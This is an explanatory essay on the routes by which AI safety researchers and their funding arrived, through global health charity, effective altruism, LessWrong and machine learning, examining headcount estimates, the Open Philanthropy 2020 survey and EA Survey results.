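# Where AI safety researchers and their funding came from: global health charity, LessWrong, machine learning and technology wealth

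## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and what counts as a route

AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Almost nobody did this work for a living in 2000, but by 2025 roughly a thousand people did, at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. Much of the non-profits' money came from people who had grown rich in technology.

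Accounts differ on where these researchers and their funding came from. Some say AI safety grew out of global health charity, when people looking for the cheapest way to save a life came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe would save more lives. Others say it began on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, and that the charity world joined later. Still others say it is a branch of machine learning, and that researchers in that field saw their systems do things nobody had intended and would have studied the problem even without bloggers or philanthropists.

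Each of these stories fits some people and institutions. The disagreement continues partly because people differ on who counts as an AI safety researcher, and partly because they mean different things by "came from". Here, a route is the chain of events that brought a person or a sum of money to AI safety.

### The communities

Evidence-based charity means giving to the programmes that trials and cost data suggest do the most good per extra dollar. In practice, this has mostly meant global health, such as bed nets against malaria. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a small number of them, was founded in 2007. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, was founded in 2009.

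Effective altruism (EA) is a wider movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, without committing in advance to a particular problem. The Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011. People often conflate the movement with global health because that was its leading cause at first. But many GiveWell donors have no interest in effective altruism, and some effective altruists joined because of AI and never gave to a health charity. Evidence that someone reached AI safety through effective altruism therefore doesn't show that global health played a part.

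The rationalist community consists of the people and groups around LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to reason well and on the danger of AI more capable than humans. Its oldest institution, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000, seven years before GiveWell. Many people have belonged to both this community and effective altruism, and much of the argument over the field's origins is about which of the two to credit for them.

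Machine learning is the study of programs that improve through data or experience. As an academic field, it is much older and larger than the other three routes. The International Conference on Machine Learning first met in 1980, and the conference now called NeurIPS first met in 1987. People enter the field through degrees, papers and jobs in universities or companies. A machine learning researcher can study why a trained system misbehaves without any theory of charity, because finding and fixing such faults is ordinary technical work.

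### Five meanings of "came from"

"Came from" can refer to at least five things: where a person first came into contact with the ideas, what persuaded her to spend her career on them, the training that gave her the skills, her first job in the field, and the source of the funding.

Take an invented researcher, Ana. In 2013, aged seventeen, she follows a link to LessWrong, reads an essay on superhuman AI and finds it far-fetched. At university she joins an effective altruism group because she wants to give to malaria charities. She pledges a tenth of her future income, and over a year of evening discussions another member brings her round to the view that AI is the more urgent problem. She then takes a doctorate in machine learning, in a department where nobody talks about catastrophe, and learns to run experiments on neural networks. In 2022 a career adviser points her to a three-month research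 fellowship, and her mentor there hires her at a small non-profit. The non-profit lives on a grant from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.)

If a survey asked Ana where she first heard of AI risk, she would say LessWrong. If it asked what most influenced her to get involved, she would probably name the student group, and a historian of that group might add that she first joined because of malaria. Her CV shows a machine learning doctorate. The fellowship would list her among its successes, and the grant records show that the money came from a technology fortune through a charity evaluator. All of these records are accurate, but none shows whether Ana would have ended up in AI safety if one of the links had been missing. Answering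 that causal question requires a different kind of evidence.

The five events can happen in a different order, and some may never happen. An engineer may join a company's safety team because the work is interesting and find the larger arguments convincing two years later, or never. People can also enter the field without changing employer. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) attributes part of a big rise in AI safety staff to a reallocation of existing effort. Todd wrote it after more than 25 conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers, and gave the example of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism that had started an AI policy think tank. For an employee who moves to AI safety within such an organisation, the "first job" in the field is a new set of tasks, and the route that matters is the one that led to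 the employer.

The route of funding is similarly ambiguous. It can mean where the donor earned the money, what persuaded the donor to spend it on AI, or who chose the recipient. For a single grant, these may be a software company, a book and a former charity analyst.

### How many people there are

Calculating the share of the field that came through each route requires an estimate of the field's size. The most detailed public estimate is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which measures the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time job's worth of work. McAleese first estimated 620 FTEs in technical work and 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. After a reader spotted an organisation entered twice, McAleese revised these to 604 and 500. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100.

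The earlier total has some support from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. In January 2023, its *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) also put the total at about 400 people, three quarters of them in technical research. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 200 to 1,000, so the two estimates agree only loosely. The charity also estimated, with even less confidence, that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles.

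McAleese built the 2025 count from a list of organisations found through web searches, an AI research tool and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship programme. After checking each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, McAleese made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The count covers 49 non-technical organisations and about 70 technical ones, which range from the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs) and Anthropic (40) to individuals working alone.

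The main objection, made in a comment by Ben Plaut, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, was that counting people who work at AI safety organisations misses a lot of safety work done in places that do not use the label, particularly universities. Plaut added that some of the missing people may do little except safety work without describing it that way. The method also overcounts, since not everyone at an AI safety organisation works on AI safety, but Plaut expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese accepted the point.

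Individual entries also look unreliable. Plaut put the Berkeley centre's technical staff at about 18, but the list has 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not the 30 listed. The list may overcount policy staff, however. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge guessed that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed posts had to do with risks from very powerful AI. One commenter on McAleese's post noticed that McAleese kept revising the figures for past years upwards, as if finding people who had been missed earlier. The commenter estimated that, if this pattern holds, the current figure is too low by 50 to 100%.

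China is the clearest gap. Plaut remarked that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has only one obvious Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a count by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, with the research groups concentrated in universities. Paper counts are an imprecise measure of jobs, and EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but ten people are unlikely to have produced that many papers.

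The estimates for earlier years call for more caution than the 2025 total. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. McAleese agreed that the new model's figure of about 50 for that year was too high. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 also comes from including more organisations in the list.

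### The 2026 mapping

In spring 2026, MATS paid a contractor to make a more thorough count by finding every organisation working on AI safety through research, policy or training, and establishing or estimating its headcount and annual spending. MATS owns the data and planned a formal report for later that year, but it appears not to have published any totals by early December 2026. McAleese's figures therefore remain the ones to use, though they are more than a year old.

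The contractor did publish some personal observations, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), several of which bear on the older list. The list omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group that the contractor says has 34 employees. It also counts 10 FTEs at the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the contractor describes as a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own. Errors of this size matter when the whole non-technical field comes to 500.

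Some counting problems would remain even with perfect information about each organisation. The contractor kept finding the same people in senior positions at several organisations, often because a funder had taken an advisory role at each, so adding up team pages counts one person three or four times. Contractors, including the one who wrote the notes, are not counted at all. Organisations that work only partly on AI are also hard to count. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in fields from biosecurity to global health, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk, and the contractor found it odd to count a fifth of a scholarship programme as part of the AI safety field.

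According to the notes, the people the contractor had seen enter the field had mostly come from related work, chiefly programming, started their careers in AI, or moved over from the rationalist community. The list does not include global health charity. But this is the impression of someone who claims at most a place on the edge of the field, and it could miss people who arrived long ago, such as someone who moved from malaria charity to AI in 2014 and by 2026 would look like a veteran of the field.

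### What the boundary does to each route's share

The table sorts the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's list by type of employer. It then adds the academics the list would be missing if the commenter who suspected an undercount of 50 to 100% was right and, as an extreme case of Plaut's objection, everyone left out worked in a university.

| Employer | FTEs listed | Share of 604 | Share if 302 academics are missing | Share if 604 academics are missing |
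|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 22% | 48% | 61% |
| AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Non-profits, start-ups, training programmes, individuals | 332 | 55% | 37% | 27% |

A researcher's employer doesn't establish how they entered the field, since a doctoral student at Berkeley may have come through LessWrong. But employer and route are probably correlated. Researchers who call their work "AI safety" and join organisations with that phrase in their names are more likely to have met the ideas in the communities that popularised it than colleagues who publish similar work as robustness or interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally). A list compiled by searching for the label will therefore tend to over-represent people who came through effective altruism and LessWrong.

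The choice of who counts as an AI safety researcher can greatly change a route's share. Suppose half of the 604 listed people first encountered the ideas through effective altruism or LessWrong, and one in ten of 604 unlisted academics did. (Both fractions are invented.) The combined share for these two routes is then 50% if only the listed people count, and 30% if the academics count too.

Who counts also depends on subject matter. 80,000 Hours counted only people working directly to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. McAleese's list includes companies that protect chatbots against attack, 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, and the AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on corporate power and present-day harms. The MATS contractor came across a group that collects accounts of psychosis linked to chatbots. Including groups like these brings in people from computer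 security, law, the civil service or consumer advocacy, and so reduces the share who come from the two communities where existential risk from AI was regularly discussed. Adding the 800 complementary roles would probably raise that share, because organisations tend to want people who already know the field to run fellowships and programmes, and they often find them inside the existing community.

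The date of the count matters at least as much. If the field had 30 people in 2015 and LessWrong had brought in 20 of them, LessWrong had supplied two thirds of the field. If all 20 were still working in the field in 2025, they would make up about 3% of McAleese's technical total, even if they had founded the organisations that employ many of the rest.

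## Surveys that compare the routes

Measuring each route's share directly would require asking a random sample of AI safety researchers how they got into the field, but nobody has the complete list of researchers needed to draw that sample. Existing surveys used available lists instead, such as a funder's contacts or effective altruism mailing lists. Their results are good for comparing influences within those circles. They are much less useful for estimating how many researchers came from outside, because few outsiders received a questionnaire.

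### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The most detailed survey is Open Philanthropy's, which ran between September and November 2020. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) and six companion posts present the results. Eli Rose worked under Claire Zabel on grants for building the effective altruism community. The two wanted to know which organisations, writings and groups had brought in promising people, so that they could make better funding decisions.

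The respondents did, or were considering, what the funder called longtermist priority work. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or at least a great deal, in deciding what to do.) AI safety was only one kind of this work. Some respondents were heading for technical AI research or AI policy, others for biosecurity or for building up the communities themselves, and a large group, many of them young, had not settled. About 15% had clear interests in two or more areas, and Rose had to judge where to put them. Of the respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, 68% had studied a science, engineering or mathematical subject, and 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities.

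The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, and whom they had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. An adviser was supposed to be willing to give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to her second-favourite organisation rather than see the person magically barred from the field. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about. Zabel made the final selection with help from colleagues and a few other advisers. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. Each respondent could claim $200 for what Rose later guessed was three hours of work.

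Invitees also had to know effective altruism and related ideas well enough, or be close enough to someone in the community, not to find the questions strange. A machine learning professor who began studying unreliable neural networks without meeting an effective altruist would not have qualified. The survey can therefore compare 80,000 Hours with LessWrong, but it can't compare either with an ordinary career in machine learning.

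Respondents also did not count equally in the main results. Advisers gave each person a weight, meant as a best guess at how much good that person's career would do from a longtermist point of view. Two people with a weight of 50 were supposed to represent as much expected good as one person with a weight of 100. One adviser weighted all 217, using basic CVs, career plans and colleagues' comments. Other advisers changed the weights they disagreed with, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, and a few were much larger. People with more years in the work tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. Rose reran the analysis without the roughly 30% of people whose weights were 25 or less, and the main results barely changed. The weights are more useful to a funder than to a historian studying how people entered a field,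 for whom it makes more sense to count each person equally.

### The four measures of influence

The questionnaire began with open questions, then showed respondents a list of 34 "influences": organisations, written works, and places where people meet or talk, online or in person. Open Philanthropy used the answers to build four measures.

| Measure | What respondents did | Did they see the list of 34? | Score |
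|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things since their early teens that had most raised the good they expected to do | No | Share of all 867 factors named |
| Free-text mentions | Wrote freely about their teens, their later life and the people who mattered to them | No | Share of respondents who mentioned the item |
| Impact points | Rated how much each item had helped or hindered them | Yes | Share of all points |
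| Top influences | Picked up to three items that had helped them most | Yes | Share of all picks |

Impact points need a scoring rule. "Slightly helped" counted 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the three matching answers for hindrance counted −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could give the strongest rating in each direction to at most three items. If someone ticked two ratings for the same item, Rose took the average, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. With $s_{ri}$ for the score that respondent $r$ gave to item $i$, and $w_r$ for the respondent's weight, the item's weighted share is

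$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_{ri}}{\sum_j \sum_r w_r\, s_{rj}}$$

The unweighted version sets every $w_r$ to 1.

The rule determines how much deep influence counts relative to shallow influence. A workshop that helped three people a lot gets 30 points, the same as a website that helped thirty people slightly. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the workshop would get 9 points and the website would still get 30. The survey answers don't show which scale is right, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that readers might disagree with its choice. The negative scores mattered less because they made up under a tenth of the points for all but a few items.

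### What the 217 respondents credited

Rose sorted the strongest influences into two tiers and did not rank the items within them. The top tier did well on most of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly for its conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford
- the works of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led that institute and wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of AI
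- the works of Eliezer Yudkowsky
- the works of Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the poor

In the second tier, which did very well on some measures and much less well on others, were OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. OpenAI owed its place to its own staff. They tended to have high weights and to report that their employer had helped them, so its score fell considerably once everyone counted equally. (The survey preceded the departures from OpenAI that led to the founding of Anthropic.)

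Influence was spread widely, with no item receiving more than 10% of the impact points. The best-scoring items had about 40 times as many points as the worst. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few projects mattered over 100 times more than the rest. Organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit among the 34 items, written works 20 to 30%, and groups and forums 10 to 20%. The top-factors measure also let respondents name people they had dealt with directly, and these people received about 30% of the credit, more than books and blogs.

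LessWrong's place in the lower tier, which makes the rationalist community appear to rank below effective altruism, partly reflects how Open Philanthropy divided up the list. It classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. Two of these covered LessWrong, one for the site before 2017 and one for the site under its new team, and respondents were supposed to credit Yudkowsky's writings separately, although many people read them on LessWrong. Someone who spent 2012 reading Yudkowsky's essays there and then attended a rationality workshop would have split the credit for one route across three entries. Effective altruism was also split, with separate entries for career advice, conferences and student groups. The tiers rank the parts of each community, and the communities as wholes could rank differently. Respondents also rated rationalist items negatively more often than other items,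 even where the net effect was strong.

GiveWell is in neither tier. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, because it feared that low scores would damage organisations more than the evidence justified. GiveWell's absence suggests that it was not among the influences respondents credited most consistently, but does not show how far behind it was. The wider movement ranked GiveWell highly that same year. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked effective altruists in general a similar question, about what had most influenced their ability to do good, and GiveWell came third, behind personal contact with other effective altruists and the 80,000 Hours website.

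The difference probably arises because GiveWell serves donors, and many effective altruists are mainly donors, whereas the 217 were planning careers. Many of the 217 may still have passed through global health charity, because questions about what helped a person most tend to favour later steps over earlier ones. Ana, the invented researcher who joined a student group because of malaria, would have good reason to say the group helped her most, because she came round to AI there.

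Singer's works are the clearest link to global poverty in the top tier, though the link is ambiguous. His best-known essay, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", is about famine relief, but he is equally famous for *Animal Liberation*. A reader can also take from either work only the general idea that one should do a lot of good for strangers.

### How far the question shapes the answer

The ranking changed considerably depending on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. Local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when respondents answered in their own words, but fell to fourth on one measure and seventh on the other when respondents worked from the list. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. Rose advised readers to more or less ignore that result, since the organisation ran the survey, could see who had given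 which answers, and may have received credit for projects it had only funded.

Individual respondents were inconsistent too. Rose looked closely at 50 of them and found that about a fifth had named an organisation, written work or forum among the four top factors in their lives, then passed it over for a different one when choosing from the list. A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer the easier question of whether they like an organisation instead of whether it changed their lives. Rose thought the answers given with the list deserved more suspicion by default, but recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

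Small numbers are another reason for caution. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Future of Humanity Institute were each named as a top factor by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, yet they ranked third to fifth on the unweighted version of that measure. Inviting a few different people could have changed their order.

The top-factors question also gives some idea of how much these communities mattered compared with everything else in a person's life. Rose estimated that 45 to 50% of the factors had a clear connection with effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. The rest included supportive families and open-minded temperaments. It is notable that the share was not higher, since the funder had picked the respondents partly for their closeness to the community, and they knew what the survey was about. The result suggests that people's character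 and upbringing mattered alongside the organisations that attracted them.

Rose found that university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the reported impact of local groups, and that four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40 to 55%. This is partly because some groups were younger than others. Even so, a student at a university without an active group was less likely to enter the field by this route, however receptive she was.

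### First contact in the 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy found that respondents first came across the ideas at a median age of 20 and in a median year of 2015, and 27% were 18 or younger at the time. Another person was involved in 36% of first encounters (79 of 217), and a friend, partner or relative was central in about a quarter of all cases. No individual had introduced more than two respondents. About 4% came across the ideas in a class, nearly always a university philosophy class.

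These figures combine several routes. Open Philanthropy asked about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a phrase it coined for the survey and defined to include longtermism, work on global catastrophes, and rationalist thinking about how to improve the world. A teenager reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and a student looking up GiveWell's recommended charities could both report a first contact with these ideas, though only the student had encountered evidence-based charity. Rose read the free-text answers and found that the "adjacent" ideas were mostly rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk.

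Thirteen respondents (6%) had found two of these clusters of ideas independently. Some knew both LessWrong and GiveWell before they learned that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy expected the real proportion to be much higher, since the questionnaire did not ask about this. For such people, the source they found first is a poor guide to which one mattered.

Rose thought most of the influences recorded in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. Respondents had usually taken two to four years after first contact to come to the notice of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Most people who had been around for a long time did not meet the survey's recency requirement, and newcomers were not yet well known. The survey therefore leaves out most of the field's founders and anyone who discovered AI safety after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It also leaves out people who started towards this work and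 gave it up, because Rose and Zabel surveyed only those they thought had succeeded.

### The EA Survey since 2014

The EA Survey is the main alternative and is much broader. Anyone who hears of it can take it, and the analysis covers people who describe themselves as effective altruists. Volunteers started it in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities later took it over. It is useful here because it has included much the same two questions for ten years. Respondents choose one answer for where they first heard of effective altruism, and can choose several for what was important in getting them involved.

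The 2014 column below comes from the counts in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues. The later columns come from Rethink Priorities for 2020, *EA Survey 2022* by Sleegers and Moss, and the 2024 round. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander that is popular with rationalists, was called Slate Star Codex until 2021. A dash means the write-up gives no overall percentage in its text.

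| | 2014 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First heard of effective altruism through (%)** | | | | |
| 80,000 Hours | 5.0 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| Personal contact | 14.6 | 16.3 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| GiveWell | 4.8 | – | – | under 5 |
| LessWrong | 31.4 | – | – | under 10 |
| Astral Codex Ten | not an option | – | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| **Important for getting involved (%)** | | | | |
| 80,000 Hours | 19.5 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
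| Personal contact | 30.8 | 35.4 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| GiveWell | 34.7 | – | – | 34.2 |
| LessWrong | 41.0 | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Astral Codex Ten | not an option | – | – | 25.4 |

The 2014 first-contact percentages are out of all 813 respondents, and the involvement percentages are out of the 770 who answered. In later rounds of the survey, LessWrong's 2014 share of first contacts appears as 39.1%. LessWrong's 255 respondents make up that share if one excludes people who answered "other" or didn't answer.

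80,000 Hours overtook LessWrong between 2014 and 2024. In 2014, LessWrong was the leading answer to both questions. In 2024, fewer than one in ten respondents named LessWrong as their introduction, while nearly three in five said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved. 80,000 Hours was the first contact for 24.6% of the newest members that year.

GiveWell introduced only about one in twenty respondents to effective altruism in 2014, and no more than that in 2024. Yet in both years about a third of respondents called it important for getting involved. It seems to have given many people who had heard of the movement elsewhere a reason to stay. Although this overall share held steady, GiveWell was less important to newer members. In the 2024 sample, it made up about 15% of all the factors chosen by the earliest members and 5.3% of those chosen by the latest.

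A source's percentage can fall even if it brings in as many people as before. In a comparison posted below the results of Sleegers and Moss, the number of respondents who came from GiveWell stayed similar from year to year, while the survey grew from just over 2,000 people in 2020 to more than 3,500 in 2022. Name changes also shift the percentages. Around 2017, the local chapters of Giving What We Can became effective altruism groups, so a student who joined the same group a year later would have chosen a different answer in the survey.

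### Who heard about the survey

The main weakness of an open survey is that each organisation's apparent importance depends on how heavily it advertised the questionnaire. Hurford and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014. LessWrong had linked to the survey, but the websites of GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can had not. LessWrong was also the largest source of respondents, and part of its lead in the table is probably due to that link.

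Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford gave the same warning about the 2017 survey, in which personal contact was the most common route and LessWrong the second. 80,000 Hours had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. It commented that promoting the survey heavily could have more than doubled the number of responses and made its own readers a larger share of them. Some reassurance came from the main effective altruism Facebook group, whose moderators required new members to write how they had heard of the movement. A sample of 100 answers broadly matched what recent joiners in the survey had reported.

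By 2024 the advertising had changed, and 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. The analysts tested how much this affected the results by excluding those respondents. The share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, moving it from second place to third. The share who called it important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%, still the highest of any factor. Excluding the 14.6% of respondents who came through Astral Codex Ten had a larger effect on that blog's results. Its share of first contacts fell from 8.4% to 4.6%, and the share who called it important for getting involved fell from 25.4% to 16.8%.

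This test probably removes some of 80,000 Hours' real recruits along with the surplus, because people who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours are more likely than others to read its emails. The two sets of figures are best read as a rough range. In both, 80,000 Hours is the most common answer to what got people involved.

### From effective altruists to AI safety researchers

None of these percentages is a share of the AI safety field, because people can complete the EA Survey without working on AI or any of the movement's other causes. In 2014, 332 of the 813 respondents analysed said they supported work on AI risk and 579 supported work on poverty, and they could choose both. The analysis also leaves out people who say the label "effective altruist" doesn't fit them. That year it left out 333 of the 1,146 people who answered the question, including any who worked on AI.

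In one earlier round of the survey, 26% of respondents who favoured AI had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. Supporters of work on poverty showed roughly the reverse pattern. The averages in the table therefore understate the rationalist community's role in bringing people to AI, at least for that period. They may also overstate GiveWell's role. In 2024, 38.2% of less engaged respondents said GiveWell was important for getting involved, compared with 30.9% of highly engaged respondents. For personal contact, the figures were 26.5% and 60.9%. People who have built careers on the movement's ideas are presumably highly engaged, so the figures for highly engaged respondents are the better guide to them.

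Together, the two surveys are fairly strong evidence that career advice, acquaintances and student groups played a large part in bringing people to AI safety through these communities in the later 2010s, and that Yudkowsky and Bostrom supplied many of the ideas. Effective altruists in general were more likely to credit GiveWell than were the people Open Philanthropy selected for their work on the far future.

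### Eleven researchers' paths

In the early 2020s, the non-profit Nonlinear published an interview study of eleven people in or close to AI safety research. It shows the order in which influences reached each person, which percentages cannot show. All eleven knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one of them. Three named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named the writings of 80,000 Hours.

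Some of the eleven came through the rationalists and their forerunners. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list around 2003, before GiveWell or LessWrong existed, and chose university courses with existential risk in mind. Alex Turner read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story in 2016 and *Superintelligence* a year later, while doing an AI doctorate on an unrelated topic, and then changed topic and supervisor.

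Others started from ethics or career advice. Scott Emmons took an ethics course in the first year of college, read Singer's *Practical Ethics*, and then moved on to *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours. Ethan Perez wanted to put a talent for mathematics and computing to good use, and 80,000 Hours suggested machine learning research. Perez turned to safety only during the doctorate that followed, particularly after reading a paper on having AI systems debate each other.

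Two paths began closer to ordinary research. Vael Gates was a neuroscience student at Berkeley whose interest in computer models of the mind led to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Gates first encountered effective altruism. Ondrej Bajgar decided that AI would be enormously important after reading an article on the blog Wait But Why, but then went into mainstream machine learning, including a job at IBM. At the field's big conferences, Bajgar came to worry that it was moving fast and that nobody was attending to the long-term effects. In a survey, both Gates and Emmons would count as people who know effective altruism, although Gates encountered it only after finding the research centre, while Emmons was drawn to the ethics before the research.

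None of the eleven short biographies mentions donating to a global health charity. This is only weak evidence, because each biography is a paragraph long and concentrates on skills and jobs. All eleven people knew effective altruism or rationality, but that is weak evidence too, because Nonlinear did not pick its subjects at random, and an organisation with roots in those communities would find such people first. In addition, Gates asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher. Most of the interviewees had a doctorate or were working towards one, often in machine learning. By contrast, an Anthropic employee who read the study said that a check of the company's technical staff some time earlier had found nobody with a machine learning PhD.

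### How much of today's field the 2020 survey could describe

The Open Philanthropy survey's age limits it as much as its choice of whom to invite. McAleese counted about 300 full-time technical AI safety posts in 2022 and 604 in 2025. If all 300 of the earlier posts already existed in autumn 2020 and lasted until 2025, the other 304 appeared after the survey and make up half of the 2025 total. Policy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 posts to 500, so on the same assumption new posts make up four fifths of that total. If the 2022 count was too low, the share of new posts would be smaller. With 400 technical posts in 2022, for example, it would be a third.

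Even if all 217 respondents had gone into AI safety and stayed, they would fill only about a fifth of the 1,104 posts in the 2025 count. Many were students or undecided in 2020, so some may have taken new posts since then, but others were planning careers in biosecurity or community building.

To see the effect on estimates of the routes, suppose that people from effective altruism and the rationalist community held 80% of the older technical posts (an invented figure). Their share in 2025 would be 40% if they took none of the newer half and 90% if they took all of it. Even perfect knowledge of the field in 2020 would therefore leave a range of 50 percentage points in the 2025 share.

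The 2024 EA Survey includes people who arrived later, but only those who call themselves effective altruists. It may therefore miss someone like an engineer who joined a government AI institute in 2024 and never had a reason to use that label.

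## From global health giving to AI risk

GiveWell introduced few people to effective altruism, but about a third of the movement's members say it was important in getting them involved, and some members now work on AI. In the usual account of how they came to do so, someone reads an argument for giving to people in extreme poverty and learns to compare charities by how much good each extra dollar does. She then meets people who make the same comparison for disasters that have not happened yet, comes to think that AI is a bigger problem than malaria, and eventually changes jobs to work on AI.

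### How the argument gets from malaria to AI

The argument for giving usually comes from Peter Singer. In a 1972 essay on famine, he imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but nobody thinks that justifies letting the child die. He argued that people in rich countries have the same duty to people dying of poverty abroad, because neither distance nor the presence of others who could help makes a moral difference. He made the case to a general audience in his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, which mentioned GiveWell but, like the essay, was not about AI.

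A reader who accepts the argument still has to choose a charity. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, told Yascha Mounk that people rarely compare charities as carefully as they would investments. A careful comparison requires putting very different benefits on one scale. GiveWell, for example, has to decide how doubling a very poor person's income compares with lowering someone's risk of death. Ajeya Cotra, who interned at GiveWell and later studied AI for Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that the surveys and studies behind such answers are not very rigorous. People who rely on these estimates get used to acting on rough numbers when they have nothing better.

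The same arithmetic applies to AI. If spending $10 million on AI safety lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million (an invented figure), it would save an average of 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, at $1,250 each. A good health charity needs a few thousand dollars to save a life, so AI safety would save more lives per dollar. But if the same money lowered the chance by only one in a billion, each life would cost $1.25 million, and the health charity would save far more. Researchers can't run a trial to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

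Counting future people changes the result again, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom made this argument in his essay "Astronomical Waste". In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra explained that the argument assumes that creating a happy person is roughly as good as saving a life, and that humanity may settle space and become very hard to wipe out. If civilisation carried on as it is, a later catastrophe could undo the benefit of preventing one today. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy was not convinced that a long future on Earth was enough to make existential risk the top priority.

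### Where people stop

On the podcast Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), Cotra said that a lot of people find the ideas sensible, give 1% or 5% of their income to GiveWell each year, and go no further. She also has friends who understand the reasoning but don't want to organise their lives around it. In her view, people willing to think so hard about how to do good tend to be those who already strongly wanted to do a lot of it.

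Others join the movement and keep their focus on poverty. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* includes a statistical model of which cause respondents chose when they could pick only one. Other things equal, people who had got involved through Giving What We Can were 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty, and those who had got involved through The Life You Can Save, the charity named after Singer's book, were 16 points more likely. Members of LessWrong were about 20 points more likely to choose the long-term future. The model explained only about 15% of the variation in responses, but it suggests that people recruited by the organisations closest to Singer's argument were less likely than others to end up working on AI. Singer had recently warned against letting existential risk become the public face of effective altruism.

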